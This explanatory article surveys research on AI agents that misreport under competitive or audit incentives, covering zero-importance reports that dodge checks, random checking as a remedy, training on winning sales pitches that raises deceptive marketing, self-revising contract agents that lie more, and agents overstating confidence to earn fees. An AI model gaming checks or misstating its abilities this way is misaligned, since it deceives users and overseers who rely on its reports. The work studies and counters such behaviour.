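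Checking mainly the factors that the model reports as important can reward it for reporting that a factor has no effect. Three trials measure a factor's effect only roughly, so even an honest report usually differs from the measurement and loses points. If a factor changes the answer half the time, an honest report of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average each time it is checked, while a report of zero avoids the check and loses nothing.

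Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the report with the highest expected score. When a factor's chance of being checked rose with its reported importance, the agent reported zero importance for 36.9% of factors and the true importance for the rest. A bonus for reporting factors led it to claim instead that irrelevant ones mattered. When the chance of a check didn't depend on the report, the agent always reported truthfully.

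Making a small part of the checking random was enough. When 10% of the same checking budget was spread evenly over all factors, about 98% of reports were honest. But the share needed depends on how precise each check is. Suppose there are five factors, two of which each change the answer half the time. With three trials per factor, by Zhang and colleagues' formula, honesty beats reporting zero for everything only if more than 45% of the checking is random. With thirty trials per factor, about 8% is enough.

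Given a list of possible reports with the expected score beside each, five language models nearly always chose to report zero under the first rule and the truth when checks were random. They adjusted their reports to these incentives much less when they had only a description of the rule.

When a coordinator checks only the winners, a high claim makes an agent more likely both to win the prize and to be checked. Agents will tend to exaggerate if the prize is worth more than they are likely to lose from the check, and to understate if it is worth less. In both cases, checking agents at random keeps them from influencing whether they are checked, but the coordinator still has to deal with the incentive the prize creates.

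### Training models to win

Developers can also encourage an agent to exaggerate by training it on the claims that won, even if they offer it no payoff. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches for real products. They had simulated customers choose between two pitches for the same product, then trained the model on the more popular one. They report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were told to be truthful.

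The two figures come from different training methods for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.28% |
| On winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| On winning pitches and customers' comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

The 14.0% increase therefore amounts to about one extra misleading pitch in 300. That is far too few to explain most of the extra sales, which must have come largely from more persuasive writing. For the other model, Qwen3-8B, training on winning pitches hardly changed sales but raised misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43%. People also chose the pitches of the Llama model trained with customers' comments in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the improvement wasn't limited to simulated customers.

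Deception was much more common in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Two agents competed for a contract, and the client, played by another model, saw only what they claimed about themselves. The same model, in a separate role as auditor, later compared the claims with the agents' true abilities but imposed no penalty. After one contest, an agent could review it and rewrite its own instructions. GPT-5's win rate then rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its messages that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%, although nobody had told it that it could deceive. Both figures rose for all six models tested.

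The agents' true abilities didn't change, so the extra wins came from how they presented themselves. It is less clear how much lying contributed. When Ying and colleagues guided the agents towards honest strategies, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest while using deception in only about 40% of its messages, though it made more false claims in total.

### Repeated play, larger groups and real stakes

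The theory predicts that reputation will matter to a proposer that expects to return. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested this over two rounds with one agent and a user who could either give it a task or do the task herself. The agent earned a fee for every task it received, even if it failed. The user learned how the agent performed only if she gave it the task, just as the foundation learns only about winners.

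Reputation can't make the agent completely honest in this game. If the user believed the agent always told the truth, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

The researchers told a language model its true chance of success so that they could separate exaggeration from honest error. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. When its reputation was at risk, it exaggerated more if the current fee mattered much more than the next one, as the theory predicts. It followed the same pattern when its reputation was safe, although the theory predicts that it should always exaggerate then. This may be because it expected the user to accept a high report only 68% of the time, when she always would.

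The effect persisted on real mathematics questions. When the model reported confidence of at least 0.9, it was right 86.8% of the time without the game but only 74.0% of the time in it. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the exaggeration they measured in the simpler experiment would eliminate 68% of what the user could gain from the agent. Most of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerated, because she could discount its high reports but still couldn't tell which of them were true.

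Less evidence exists on how the number of competitors affects exaggeration. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compared debates among four and ten language models. In both, the models boasted only a little unless their instructions stressed competition, which increased boasting. But boasting in a debate isn't the same as making a false claim about one's chance of being right. Zhou and colleagues always used six agents with two places, and El and Zou always compared two pitches, so neither study tested the effect of the number of competitors.

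The agents in these experiments also had little at stake, because in most experiments the prize was a number in the instructions and nothing happened to an agent that lost. Training comes closer to a real consequence, because the winning claims shape what the model does next. But agents don't always exaggerate when they compete. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ranked the partners they wanted, and they mostly told the truth under rules where lying couldn't help them. Under rules where lying could help, some agents used it to get better matches at others' expense, but other attempts backfired.

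Someone who runs such a system can test this directly by holding the answers fixed and asking again for confidence under a different rule, as Zhou and colleagues did. Repeating the test with two, five and ten agents, and with penalties that carry over to later rounds, would show whether exaggeration grows with competition, as it does in the model with a proportional penalty.
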